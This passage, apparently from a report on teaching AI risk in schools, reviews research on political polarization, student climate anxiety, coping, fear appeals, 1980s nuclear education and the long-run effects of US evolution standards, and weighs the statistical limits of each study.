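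This is the opposite of what Kahan and colleagues found in adults. Stevenson and colleagues suggest that worldviews are still forming at this age and influence pupils' beliefs about climate less. They also point out that Kahan's adults took a general science and maths test, while the pupils answered questions about climate change. Drummond and Fischhoff's data slightly support this second explanation, since knowledge of the polar regions was not associated with a wider political gap among adults, but that result also comes from the small climate sample.

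Causation could run either way, as with the finding that AI experts who know more about safety ideas are more concerned. Pupils who accept that humans are warming the planet may pay more attention when a teacher explains how. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Unconfounding knowledge from cultural identity*, Kahan liked the study but questioned its measure of knowledge. A test of climate knowledge may partly measure identity, since a pupil from a sceptical family may know what scientists say about the causes of warming and still mark it as false.

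Political bias can affect adolescents too. In NC State University's *Lessons for Educators on Teaching Climate Change*, researchers discuss their 2021 experiment on how worldview, knowledge of the mechanism of climate change and skill with numbers influence students' written arguments about it. They reported evidence of ideologically motivated reasoning among young people. At best, then, political identity matters less in the early teens.

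### Pupils who influenced their parents

Some of the same researchers later tested actual teaching. Lawson et al. (2019) randomly assigned 26 science teachers in coastal North Carolina either to use a new climate curriculum with pupils aged 10 to 14 or to teach as usual. In the new lessons, pupils studied how climate affects local wildlife, did an outdoor project and interviewed a parent. The phrase "climate change" was deliberately left out of the interview. According to Scientific American, pupils asked their parents how they had seen the weather change, or whether they had ever seen the sea level rise.

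Pupils and parents rated their concern about climate change at the start and end of the school year, on a scale from −8 to +8. Concern rose by 2.05 points more among taught pupils than among untaught ones. Among the parents of taught pupils, who had no lessons themselves, it rose by 4.29 points more than among the parents of untaught pupils. Lawson et al. report that concern rose most among conservative parents, who had started out least concerned. They also report that it rose more among fathers than mothers, and more among parents of daughters than parents of sons.

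The results are encouraging, but there are several reasons for caution:

- Five teachers dropped out, citing class time lost to a hurricane, and four of them were in the group using the new curriculum. Only 15 stayed for both years.
- All the teachers used the curriculum in the second year, so only the first year offers a randomized comparison with classes that were not using it.
- About 43% of eligible households took part. Parents who fill in a survey about climate change may be the ones who already talk about it with their children.
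- It is odd that the effect on parents was twice the effect on pupils if it reached the parents only through the pupils. Lawson et al. conclude that the pupils' increased concern fully explains the parents', but in their own analysis the curriculum still added about 1.6 points to parents' concern after they had accounted for the pupils' change.

The finding about conservative parents is weaker still. For each point that a child's concern rose, a conservative parent's concern rose by an extra 0.12 points, with a standard error of 0.07. Researchers normally treat an estimate as more than chance only if it is at least about twice its standard error. The estimate for conservative parents is 1.8 times its standard error, and those for fathers and daughters are 1.1 and 1.4 times. These ratios are inconsistent with the significant results that Lawson et al. report for all three groups. One can reasonably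 conclude that conservative parents did not turn against the lessons, but not that they responded more than other parents did.

A school that copied this for AI would face a problem that climate teachers don't, because how much to worry about AI catastrophe is an open question. Lessons designed to make parents more worried would be directive teaching of the whole family. The interview would still be a good exercise. Pupils could ask how AI has changed a parent's work, and what the parent would want to know before trusting an AI system with it.

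### Party differences over AI

Between 2023 and 2026, American liberals became more worried that AI could end humanity, while conservatives' level of concern hardly changed. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026.

Other polls from 2026 found party gaps of very different sizes. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports on interviews with 2,140 adults in late September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports on a poll from the same month. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) published survey results in July. NBC News polled 1,000 registered voters in February and March, according to The Washington Times (2026). The Greek Courier (2026) printed those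 results by party.

| Opinion | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society (University of Wisconsin–Madison) | 85% | 87% | 84% |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 76% | Not given | 54% |
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 45% | 29% |
| Negative view of AI (The Greek Courier) | 56% | 48% | 33% |

Nearly everyone thinks AI carries some risk, but Democrats are much more likely to call the risk very serious. Whether AI appears to be a partisan issue therefore depends on whether a pollster asks if the risk exists or how serious it is.

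Americans agree more about what the government should do. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and AP-NORC found similar shares in both parties. In the same poll, neither party had a clear lead in trust on AI, with 23% trusting the Democrats more, 21% the Republicans more, and 39% neither.

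AI also matters less to voters than their fears would suggest. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of voters in a poll from May and June thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. People probably risk little by disagreeing with friends about an issue few care much about, so identity-protective reasoning about AI should be weak for now.

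Age differences also depend on the question. In the NBC poll, voters aged 18 to 34 were among the most hostile to AI, with negative views outnumbering positive ones by 44 percentage points, while men over 50 were slightly positive. But a Quinnipiac University poll in March found similar levels of concern in every age group, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026). Young people may dislike AI for reasons other than danger, such as its effect on jobs.

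Less is known about how education relates to views of AI. Fox News (2026) found in an April poll that 60% of women without a college degree had an unfavourable view of AI, making them one of the most negative groups. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found that people on lower incomes tended to see AI as a threat and people on higher incomes as a benefit. Neither result shows whether the party gap is wider among graduates, as surveys found for climate change.

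AI risk now seems to be between genetically modified food and climate change in how politically polarized it is. The party gap is in the same direction as on climate, but a majority of Republicans also think AI is developing too fast. This could change as politicians take sides. President Trump has resisted slowing AI development, as Ortutay and Sanders note, and conservatives may follow him. If Drummond and Fischhoff are right that educated people are the first to learn which side their group has taken, the gap should widen first among graduates. Pollsters could check this by reporting party differences separately for people with and without degrees.

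### When to teach AI risk

These studies support teaching AI risk soon, starting in early secondary school. Pupils who learn how loss of control might happen before they learn which party worries about it have less of a party position to defend. The party gap is also growing. On the question about the end of humanity, it went from 3 points in one direction to 17 in the other in three years, so pupils may be more divided if schools wait for the subject to become less contentious.

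The evidence for teaching AI risk to younger pupils is weaker than the evidence for starting to teach it soon. Only Stevenson's survey suggests that younger pupils are less partisan in how they use what they know, and it did not compare them with older people who took the same test. Younger pupils are also less able to judge a forecast, and some may find the subject more frightening.

The surveys of adults provide little evidence about what happens in a lesson. Most respondents had left school years earlier, and they answered questions about antibiotics and the price of a bat and ball, not about how they had been taught. A good teacher can correct a misunderstanding, make a sceptical student feel welcome and choose examples that don't favour one party. Kahan and colleagues recommend using speakers from different communities, so that accepting the evidence does not seem like joining the other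 side. The trial of conflict-reducing evolution videos is a reason to think this kind of approach can work in a classroom.

An AI course also needs a different measure of polarization from the one used in climate surveys, because informed pupils may reasonably disagree about AI catastrophe. A gap between conservative and liberal pupils' estimates of its likelihood does not prove that the course failed. It would be more worrying if one group could not say what the median expert thinks, or could not give the best argument for the view it rejects. Where school rules allow, a teacher can test both with an anonymous quiz that includes one question about the pupil's politics.

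## Studies of worry and hope among students

Starting early may keep AI lessons ahead of party politics, but it also means telling twelve-year-olds that some experts expect a catastrophe. Climate teachers face the same problem, and psychologists have surveyed young people's feelings about climate change many times since 2021. The survey results are easy to misread, because "climate anxiety" can mean anything from mild concern to being unable to sleep.

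### Worry, distress and clinical anxiety

Ordinary worry means thinking about something bad that may happen. It is unpleasant but can be useful, as when worry about an exam leads a pupil to revise. Distress becomes impairing when it interferes with sleep, schoolwork or friendships. Clinical anxiety is a disorder that clinicians diagnose when symptoms last and cause serious difficulty. Common questionnaires measure different parts of this range.

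| Instrument | What it asks about | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Single question | How worried a person is about climate change | Ordinary worry |
| Climate Change Worry Scale | How often worries about the climate return | Persistent worry |
| Hogg Eco-Anxiety Scale | How often a person feels afraid, broods or sleeps badly because of the environment | Distress, with a few items on impairment |
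| Climate Change Anxiety Scale | Trouble concentrating, working or seeing friends because of climate change | Impairment |
| Depression Anxiety Stress Scales | General symptoms, without mentioning climate | Severity of symptoms, but not a diagnosis |

Estimates of climate anxiety and worry among young people vary greatly with the instrument used. Rodney-Wolf, Eisenschmidt and Schmitz (2026), in *Climate change-related anxiety and worry in children, adolescents, and young adults*, reviewed 51 studies and found prevalence estimates from 18% to 90%. In a Norwegian study of 128,484 pupils, 38% were at least quite worried about climate change. But 1,065 Spanish adolescents averaged only 16 on the Climate Change Anxiety Scale, which runs from 13 to 65. Many young people worry about the climate, but far fewer seem to have trouble functioning because of it.

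Kühner and Zacher (2026), in *Climate change knowledge is associated with greater worry but less anxiety*, tested the climate knowledge of 1,152 German adults up to four times over nine months. People who knew more were somewhat more worried but reported slightly less impairment. When the same person's score changed between tests, their impairment did not change with it, so the study does not show that learning about climate change reduces impairment.

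### The ten-country survey

The most cited figures come from *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, 1,000 in each of ten countries. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and 25% were moderately worried. Three-quarters said the future was frightening, 56% that humanity was doomed, and 39% that they were hesitant to have children. About 45% said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives.

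The respondents belonged to online panels whose members collect points for answering surveys. They did not know the topic before they started, so people who care about the climate had no special reason to sign up. But the panels left out people without internet access and, in some places, people who did not speak English. Each country also counted equally in the average, whatever its population. The share who reported harm to their daily lives was 74% in India and the Philippines, 66% in Nigeria, 28% in the UK and 26% in the United States. Without India, Nigeria and the Philippines, the average falls from 45% to 34%.

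The wording of the question is a bigger problem. *Poll Questions*, the questionnaire published by Hickman, Marks and colleagues, shows that the figure for daily life comes from one yes-or-no item covering nine activities, including eating, school, sleeping and having fun. A student who sometimes loses concentration and one who can no longer attend school would both answer yes.

The questions about emotions were also yes-or-no, and some people tend to answer yes whatever the question. That might explain why 29% said climate change made them feel indifferent, though only 5% said they were not worried. It might also explain why people who reported harm to their daily lives felt slightly more reassured by governments than other respondents did. This second result fits poorly with Hickman and colleagues' argument that government inaction adds to young people's distress, although differences between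 countries could also explain the result. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure mental health.

Newer surveys still find widespread worry. *Hope and Fear*, a study of older adolescents in Northern California, cites a 2023 survey of young Americans in which 85% were worried and 38% reported effects on daily life. The second figure is higher than the 26% in 2021, but the two surveys drew their samples differently. In a survey that Rodney-Wolf and colleagues include, 98% of adolescents in a flood-prone part of Bangladesh said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives, compared with 67% in the capital.

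These figures do not show that teaching causes anxiety. The surveys did not compare taught and untaught pupils, and young people also learn about climate change from the news, their parents and the weather. One Spanish study did find more worry among pupils at "eco-schools", which build environmental topics into the curriculum. The lessons may have caused the worry, or families who were already concerned may have chosen those schools.

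### Distress before and after lessons

The clearest evidence that lessons can raise distress comes from Ireland. In *A randomized controlled trial of the effect of a nature-based intervention*, Glynn, Dwyer and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 86 girls aged 15 and 16 at one school to either their usual lessons or a four-week programme. Girls in the programme received weekly messages about climate change and what they could do about it, then went on a half-day trip where they planted trees and helped restore a river.

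On the Hogg scale, which runs from 0 to 39, eco-anxiety rose by 5.5 points in the programme group, despite the tree planting, and fell by 1.7 in the other group. Girls in the programme also improved on a test of "climate capability", which covers understanding, motivation and support for collective action. Those whose capability rose most also tended to become more anxious. The increase in anxiety was in fear, brooding and worry about their own effect on the planet. The items on behaviour, such as trouble sleeping or working, showed no clear difference between the groups. The programme therefore seems to have made the girls more troubled without making it noticeably harder for them to function, at least in the short term.

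Other programmes have had different results. *Climate anxiety among nursing students* describes a randomized trial in which students who followed a video programme on climate change reported less climate-related trouble with thinking than a control group. The nursing students were older than the Irish girls and were training for a job in which they could use what they learned.

Two University of California courses also show that climate teaching need not leave students worse off. *Effects of a Novel Psychosocial Climate Resilience Course on Climate Distress* (2025) followed students in a ten-week elective that combined expert interviews with meditation, discussion and group projects. Their distress fell and was still lower five months later among those who answered the survey again, but their impairment scores did not change. They became less likely to believe that humanity was doomed, but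 also less likely to believe that it would do what was needed.

*Effects of Climate Solutions Education on Youth Climate Change Beliefs* (2025) reports on 374 students who took a course on climate solutions. The share who expected global warming to harm them a great deal rose from 33% to 43%, while the share who thought people would successfully reduce it rose from 5% to 16%. Stress and wellbeing did not change significantly. So students can come to see a threat as both more serious and more solvable.

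Neither California study had a comparison group, and distress can fall for reasons unrelated to a course. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Creative Arts and Philosophical Inquiry Intervention* compared primary school classes that took a seven-week programme to help with eco-anxiety with classes on a waiting list. Eco-anxiety fell by similar amounts in both groups. Without the waiting-list classes, the programme would have looked like a success.

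### Three ways of coping

Maria Ojala, a Swedish psychologist, has studied how young people cope with worry. *Eco-anxiety in children* sets out the types of coping she describes. In problem-focused coping, a person looks for information or tries to do something about the problem. In meaning-focused coping, the person accepts that the problem is serious and finds reasons for hope, for example by trusting scientists or remembering that people have solved hard problems before. Emotion-focused coping includes distraction, seeking comfort from friends, and de-emphasizing the threat by deciding that it is exaggerated or will only affect other people.

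*Positive Youth Development in the Context of Climate Change* summarizes a study of 321 Swedish adolescents with an average age of 17. Pupils who used problem-focused or meaning-focused coping felt more able to help the environment and did more for it. Those who used problem-focused coping also had more negative feelings, because they worried more, while those who used meaning-focused coping were more satisfied with their lives. Among pupils who used a lot of problem-focused coping, those who also used meaning-focused coping had fewer negative feelings.

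These findings are correlations, and cheerful pupils may simply find it easier to see reasons for hope. *Meaning making and fostering radical hope* notes that researchers have yet to validate Ojala's model across different groups of children. It also warns that focusing on personal action can lead to guilt or burnout when nobody can solve the problem alone.

Ojala also distinguishes constructive hope from hope based on denial. Pupils with constructive hope think that climate change is serious and that people can do something about it, while pupils whose hope is based on denial think there is little to worry about. In Ojala's surveys, constructive hope was associated with more environmentally friendly behaviour, and hope based on denial with less. Researchers who ask pupils only whether they are hopeful would not be able to tell the two kinds apart.

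This distinction needs care with AI. Denying that people cause global warming is a mistake about a settled question, but a student can have good reasons to think that an AI catastrophe is very unlikely. A questionnaire copied from climate research might classify Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that people can keep control of AI by ordinary means, as in denial. A better test would be whether students can explain why they are hopeful.

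Teachers' reactions also seem to matter. Ojala found more constructive hope among Swedish pupils who said their teachers accepted negative emotions and kept a positive, solution-oriented outlook. Pupils who felt that teachers did not take their emotions seriously were more likely to play down climate change. Finnegan's *Educating for hope and action competence* (2022) found the same link between these teaching practices and hope among 512 students aged 16 to 18 in England. But the students rated both their teachers and their own hope, and hopeful students may see their teachers more favourably.

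In England, 36% of students used both positive and negative words when asked to describe their feelings about the future in three words. Distress predicted going to protests more strongly than hope did, while hope was the stronger predictor of joining environmental activities at school. If teachers tried to remove all worry, students might also lose a reason to act.

### Frightening messages with and without a remedy

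Health researchers have long tested whether frightening people changes what they do. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers covering about 27,000 people. Frightening messages moved people towards the recommended attitude, intention or behaviour by an average of d = 0.29. The effect was 0.43 when the message also told people that they could take the recommended action or that it would work (an efficacy statement), and 0.21 when it did not.

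So frightening messages worked better when they offered a remedy, but on average they still had some effect without one. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which fear backfired. But an earlier meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) found that a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. It used experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour.

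The main limitation for teachers is that these studies measured persuasion. A message that got people to stop smoking but also kept them awake at night would count as a success in the average effect. Health campaigns also recommend an action, such as getting a vaccine, while a course on an open question should not try to make students favour one policy. The results support telling students what people can do about a danger, but they don't show that this prevents distress.

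### Nuclear lessons in the 1980s

Nuclear war is in some ways a closer precedent for AI risk than climate change is. It could kill a large part of humanity, experts disagreed about how likely it was, and a child could do almost nothing to prevent it.

In the early 1980s a new American group, Educators for Social Responsibility, published *Dialogue*, a teaching guide to nuclear issues. In 1983 the National Education Association, the largest American teachers' union, and the Union of Concerned Scientists produced *Choices*, a junior high school unit on the bombing of Hiroshima, the arms race and ways to resolve conflicts.

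Critics objected at once. President Reagan told a rival union that the material seemed aimed more at frightening and brainwashing children than at teaching them. In Britain, Caroline Cox and Roger Scruton attacked similar "peace studies" courses in a 1984 pamphlet. Two years later, partly because of this argument over nuclear lessons, Parliament passed the rules on political balance that are now in the Education Act 1996. Those rules apply to teaching about AI policy in England today.

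The research on children's fear was also disputed. The psychiatrists William Beardslee and John Mack surveyed more than a thousand American pupils between 1978 and 1980, and many described fear and doubts about their future. But the sample was not random, and some questions were leading, such as whether nuclear developments had affected pupils' plans to marry or have children. Joseph Adelson and Chester Finn argued in "Terrorizing Children", a 1985 *Commentary* article, that weak studies were being used to justify lessons that could themselves frighten children. The psychiatrist Robert Coles thought the fear was strongest in well-off families whose parents were politically active.

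Better surveys showed that the fear was not just a product of leading questions. Monitoring the Future, a national survey of American high school seniors, asked about nuclear war along with other problems. The share who often worried about nuclear war rose from about 7% in 1976 to about 31% in 1982. Most of that increase came before schools had the new curricula, so the lessons cannot have caused that part. It more likely reflected the news. The curricula may still have added to pupils' fear, but researchers rarely compared classes that used them with classes that did not.

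A later Finnish study followed high school students for five years from the early 1990s. Those who had often feared nuclear war were more likely to have common mental disorders as young adults. The fear may have harmed them, or it may have been an early sign of a tendency to anxiety that the researchers' adjustments did not capture. Either way, a pupil who thinks about catastrophe every week deserves a teacher's attention.

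### How worried are young people about AI?

Many polls ask young people how they feel about AI without asking what worries them. Gallup found that 41% of Americans aged 13 to 28 felt anxious about AI in 2025 and 42% in 2026. Over the same year, the share who felt angry rose from 22% to 31%, and the share who felt excited fell from 36% to 22%. Anxious respondents could have been thinking about cheating, deepfakes, unemployment or extinction.

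Worry about jobs is common. In the Harvard Youth Poll of autumn 2025, 59% of Americans aged 18 to 29 saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, and about half of the Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024 worried about AI's effect on theirs. There is much less evidence on whether students worry about extinction from AI. Many of those undergraduates thought that reducing this risk should be a global priority, but people can think so without being worried.

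In the most relevant poll of teenagers, also from 2024, YouGov surveyed about 1,000 Americans aged 13 to 18 for the Center for Youth and AI, a youth-led group. More were concerned about AI-generated misinformation (59%) and deepfakes (58%) than about advanced AI escaping human control (47%). Teenagers were less pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives. In a Pew Research Center survey from autumn 2025, 36% of those aged 13 to 17 expected AI to affect them positively over the next twenty years, and 15% expected it to affect them negatively.

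All these polls predate the warnings of September 2026, so they may understate how many teenagers now think about extinction. Shammas reported for CNN that parents were alarmed, but this does not show how alarmed their children are. In *Let's have open and intelligent conversations with our children about AI*, Bernard and McNall (2026) say that specialists are seeing the effects in schools, but they give no figures, and McNall founded a company that sells programmes to schools.

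These polls also don't measure impairment. Researchers who want to measure it should check what their questionnaire covers, because a widely used "AI anxiety" scale from 2019 includes anxiety about learning to use AI and about losing a job to it. A student could score high on it without ever thinking about loss of control.

### What can a fifteen-year-old do?

Climate teachers can suggest personal actions that help a little. Researchers estimated that the changes reported by students on the California solutions course cut their emissions by 0.3 tons of carbon dioxide a year, or 1.4%. Pupils have no equivalent way to reduce the risk of AI catastrophe. A pupil who gives up chatbots has no noticeable effect on whether a company trains a dangerous system, and a teacher who suggests otherwise is misleading the class.

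*Considering the role of behaviors in sustainability and climate change education* describes how students may also become distressed when teachers urge them to solve, through their own behaviour, a problem they think can't be solved that way. According to *A wise person plants a tree*, acting alone on climate change can deepen distress, while acting with others may reduce it.

Pupils can do more about present harms. They can check a chatbot's claims, refuse to share a deepfake of a classmate, and help write their school's rules on AI. These actions work against those harms, but the teacher should explain that learning to spot a deepfake, for example, doesn't make loss of control of AI less likely.

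For the larger risks, the actions a teacher can honestly suggest are mostly civic. A pupil in England could respond to the consultation on the draft national curriculum and say whether it should cover loss of control. Pupils elsewhere can write to a representative to support or oppose a pause in AI development. In 1982 Samantha Smith, a ten-year-old from Maine, wrote to the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov about nuclear war, and he invited her to visit the Soviet Union. Most letters achieve far less, and pupils should know that. The teacher should leave them free to take either side or to write nothing.

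Some pupils will ask whether they should work on AI safety when they grow up. This is a reasonable ambition, but a fifteen-year-old will be in their twenties before they can do much professional research. If the people who expect a catastrophe within ten years are right, that may be too late, so suggesting a future career is a poor answer to a pupil who is frightened now.

Ojala's work suggests that knowing other people are working on a problem, and understanding what they are doing, can be enough to give a pupil constructive hope, even without a personal remedy. A teacher can describe how researchers test AI systems and how governments are considering rules, without promising that either will succeed. Bernard and McNall suggest telling a worried child that experts are slowing down and adding safety checks because they are concerned. This is a good answer only if it is true, and a teenager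 can check whether it is.

The teacher can also say that preventing an AI catastrophe is a job for adults, above all for governments and the companies that build the systems. Hickman and colleagues similarly object to the idea that anxious young people should be the ones to act on climate change. A student who has stopped sleeping or coming to school needs help from a counsellor or doctor, and should not have to write to a politician to feel better.

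## Curriculum reforms and their effects on adult beliefs and careers

The classroom trials and courses on evolution and climate change followed students for about a year at most, but natural experiments can show whether school lessons still affect people in adulthood. In *Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom*, Benjamin Arold (2022) used reforms of American state science standards to test whether pupils who were supposed to learn more about evolution were more likely to believe in it as adults and to become scientists.

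The figures below come from the September 2022 working paper. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in 2024 as *Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom*, with the same design and the same three main results, though individual estimates may have changed in review.

### Scoring the standards

State science standards list what public school pupils should know in each grade. Lawrence Lerner scored their treatment of evolution in 2000, and Louise Mead and Anton Mates did so again in 2009. Scores run from 0 (no coverage, or a creationist version) to 1 (very comprehensive coverage). A state gained credit for using the word "evolution", for covering the evolution of living things, humans, the Earth and the universe, and for connecting these topics. It lost credit for creationist jargon and for disclaimers in textbooks.

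Between 2000 and 2009 the score rose in 22 states, fell in 15 and stayed the same in 13, counting the District of Columbia as a state and leaving out Iowa, which had no standards in 2000. Florida's score rose from 0.16 to 0.91 when the state replaced standards that never used the word "evolution". Connecticut's score fell from 1.00 to 0.59.

Increases averaged 0.36, but cuts averaged only 0.13, and seven of the 15 cuts were 0.05 or less. Arold reports every result as the effect of moving from 0 to 1, which is a larger change than any state made, although Kansas came close.

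### Why the year of a reform is close to accidental

A state is more likely to cut evolution from its standards when its voters are turning against it, and their children would probably have believed in evolution less even without the change. Arold's argument therefore relies on the exact year of a reform being unrelated to such shifts in opinion.

A state board of education decides on new standards by majority vote. Governors appoint the members in some states and voters elect them in others, and terms can last up to nine years. Once a new majority forms, drafting and public hearings can take months or years. A change in public opinion may therefore affect lessons quickly in one state and much later in another.

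The votes can also be very close. Florida's board adopted its new standards in February 2008 by four votes to three, after a last-minute change from "evolution" to "the scientific theory of evolution". In 2009 the Texas board twice rejected drafts that cast doubt on evolution, both times by eight votes to seven, before passing a subtler version by 13 to 2. Neither reform followed a change of governing party. So two pupils born a year apart could start high school under different standards for reasons that had little to do with them or their families.

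### The regression

Arold estimates the effect with this equation:

Y = β × Score + γ × X + δ + λ + θ + ε

- Y is the outcome for one person. For belief, it is 1 if the person agrees that humans developed from earlier animals and 0 otherwise.
- Score is the evolution score of the standards in force when and where the person started high school, because most pupils study biology in their first year there. β is the effect of raising the score from 0 to 1.
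- X stands for personal characteristics such as sex, race and, for belief, the religion in which the person grew up. γ is the effect of each.
- δ is the state fixed effect, a separate constant for each state. It removes lasting differences between states, for example that one has always been more religious than another.
- λ is the cohort fixed effect, a constant for each year of birth or of starting high school. It removes changes that affected the whole country.
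- θ is a constant for the year of the test or survey.
- ε is everything else that affects the outcome.

Suppose that 50% of Floridians who started high school just before the reform believe in evolution, compared with 62% of those who started just after it. Suppose also that belief rises from 55% to 58% over the same years in states without a reform. The state constants remove Florida's lower starting point and the cohort constants remove the national rise of 3 points, which leaves a 9-point increase in Florida. Florida's score rose by 0.75, so β would be 9 ÷ 0.75, or 12 points. The actual regression makes comparisons like this across all the states at once.

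### Knowledge, belief and careers

The data on knowledge come from a national science test that 15,520 public school pupils took in their last year of high school, between 1996 and 2009. The data on belief come from the General Social Survey, in which 1,801 adults in the sample were asked the question about human origins between 2006 and 2016. For careers, Arold used data on 6.46 million adults from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. That survey doesn't record where people went to school, so Arold assumed that they started high school in the state where they were born.

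The last column of the table multiplies each effect by 0.36, the size of the average increase in score.

| Outcome | Average | Effect of going from 0 to 1 | Effect as a share of the average | Effect of an average expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution questions answered correctly | 32% | 5.8 points | 18% | 2.1 points |
| Belief in human evolution as an adult | 58% | 33.3 points | 57% | 12 points |
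| Working in the life sciences | 0.15% | 0.035 points | 23% | 0.013 points |

The effect on belief is surprisingly large. Arold calculates a "persuasion rate" of 79%, which is the effect divided by the share of people who do not believe in evolution. Comparable studies of the news media have found rates between 3% and 65%. The standards also seem to change belief by 33 points but test answers by only 6, which is odd. One explanation is that the test questions were hard, and a person can accept that humans evolved without being able to read an evolutionary tree. Another is that the estimate is too high, because 1,801 people is only about 35 per state. The margin of error runs from about 12 to 54 points.

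The effect on belief was larger for people raised as mainline Protestants (44.6 points) than for those raised as evangelicals (17.6 points), according to *The Costs of Canceling Darwin* (Arold, 2022), a summary for general readers.

More coverage of evolution in the standards did not make people measurably less religious. Arold checked 13 measures, including belief in God, prayer and churchgoing, and found no significant effect on any of them or their average. The same was true of 17 political measures, such as being a Republican or opposing same-sex marriage. This should reassure parents who fear that biology lessons will make their children lose their faith. However, the average religious effect has a margin of error from about −16 to +10 points, so the study can rule out a collapse in religiosity but not a modest decline.

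### Four people in ten thousand

According to the summary for general readers, comprehensive coverage of evolution, compared with none, raises the probability of working in the life sciences by 0.04 percentage points, or 23%. Both figures are correct because the baseline probability is so low that an increase of 0.04 percentage points raises it by 23%.

About 15 in every 10,000 people in the sample worked in the life sciences. An increase of 0.035 percentage points is 3.5 more people in 10,000, or about 4 after rounding. Dividing 3.5 by 15 gives 23%. (Anyone who divides the rounded 4 by 15 will get 27% and may wrongly suspect a mistake.)

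A school can use the absolute effect, 0.04 percentage points, to estimate how many of its pupils will end up in a different job. With 200 pupils in each year group, a school that went from no coverage to full coverage would produce about one extra life scientist every 14 years. A government can use the relative effect, 23%, to estimate how much the profession would grow. In a national year group of four million, the same change would add about 1,400 life scientists. Someone who reads only the relative effect might think a quarter of the class would become biologists, and someone who reads only the absolute effect might think it is too small to matter.

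Press summaries can confuse percentage changes with percentage-point changes. Arold estimated that if every state adopted highly comprehensive standards, belief in evolution would rise by 20% of its average, or about 12 percentage points. The Leibniz Association's *Teaching the theory of evolution* (2022) reported that the share of Americans who reject evolution could fall by 20 percentage points. Claims about AI safety courses need the same check, because so few people work in the field that a course could triple a student's chance of joining it and still change only a handful of careers.

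### Standards and actual lessons

Teachers may not change their lessons when a state changes its standards, and many biology teachers avoid conflict over evolution regardless of the standards. Arold (2023) argues in *Do School Curricula Matter to Students in the Long Run?* that textbooks, state exams and the threat of lawsuits still push teachers to follow the standards. In Berkman and Plutzer's 2007 survey, 88% of biology teachers agreed that when they taught evolution, they focused heavily on what students needed to meet the standards.

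Arold also used that survey to compare teachers in different states in the same year. Going from a standards score of 0 to 1 was associated with a 33-percentage-point increase in the share of teachers who spent at least five hours on evolution, but with no clear difference in whether they emphasized the scientific consensus. Because this compares different states at one point in time, it cannot show that the standards caused the extra hours. If some teachers ignored the standards, the study understates what the lessons can do, but it still measures the effect of the decision a state board controls.

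### Changes that happened at the same time

A reform might coincide with something else that made young people more scientific or less religious. Arold checked for this with placebo tests, which look for effects where the reform should have none. Arold found no change in pupils' knowledge of other scientific topics, such as energy and climate, in adults' answers to questions on subjects such as lasers and antibiotics, or in the share of people working in any of 25 non-scientific fields. Among pupils at private schools, which do not have to follow the standards, the estimated effect on knowledge of evolution was close to zero. But only 3,160 private school pupils took the test, so the study could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in public schools.

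One of these checks is less reassuring, because the share of people working in the physical sciences rose by 0.042 points, slightly more than the rise in the life sciences. That increase is hard to attribute to evolution lessons, even though they might make science in general more appealing. Interest in science may have grown in the reforming states for some other reason. However, the effect within the life sciences was concentrated in biology, where it was 39% of the average.

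Some states may also have been changing gradually before they reformed. When Arold allowed each state its own trend over time, the estimated effect on belief nearly doubled, from 33 to 62.5 points, while the effects on knowledge and careers could no longer be distinguished from zero. This test is demanding because it leaves little information for estimating the effects, but such a large change still makes the true size of the effect on belief uncertain.

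### The problem with staggered reforms

Economists have recently found that regressions of this kind can be biased when places reform in different years. For example, Georgia expanded its evolution coverage in 2004 and Florida in 2008. The regression may use Georgia as a comparison for Florida, even though Georgia's pupils had already spent four years under the new standards. If the effect of Georgia's reform was still growing, the regression would subtract that growth from Florida's result and could even make a helpful reform look harmful.

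Arold repeated the analysis with a method by Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna that compares reforming states only with states that had not yet reformed or never did. The method requires separate estimates for states that cut coverage of evolution and states that expanded it.

| Outcome | States that cut evolution | States that expanded it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | −5.6 points | +2.8 points, not significant |
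| Belief | −27.4 points | +19.8 points, not significant |
| Working in the life sciences | −0.036 points | +0.007 points, not significant |

All six estimates are in the expected direction. After Arold dropped the people with the highest and lowest scores, the effects of expansion on knowledge and belief became significant, but the effect on careers did not. The evidence that evolution lessons affect careers therefore comes mostly from states that removed material. It gives little support to the idea that adding a topic will draw more people into a field.

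The estimated effect of the cuts may also be implausibly large for such small edits to a state document, a problem Arold does not discuss. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method normally accounts only for whether a state has reformed, not by how much. If Arold used it that way, cuts averaging 0.13 reduced belief by 27 points, while the main regression would predict a reduction of about 4.

The career result, the weakest of the three, also misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance once Arold corrects for testing many outcomes, some of which will look significant by luck. After the correction, the probability of seeing a career effect at least this large if there were none is 6 to 8%. It is reasonable to conclude that standards changed what pupils learned and probably what they later believed. The size of the effect on belief is very uncertain, and the effect on careers is only a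 plausible hypothesis.

### Politics textbooks in China and religion lessons in Germany

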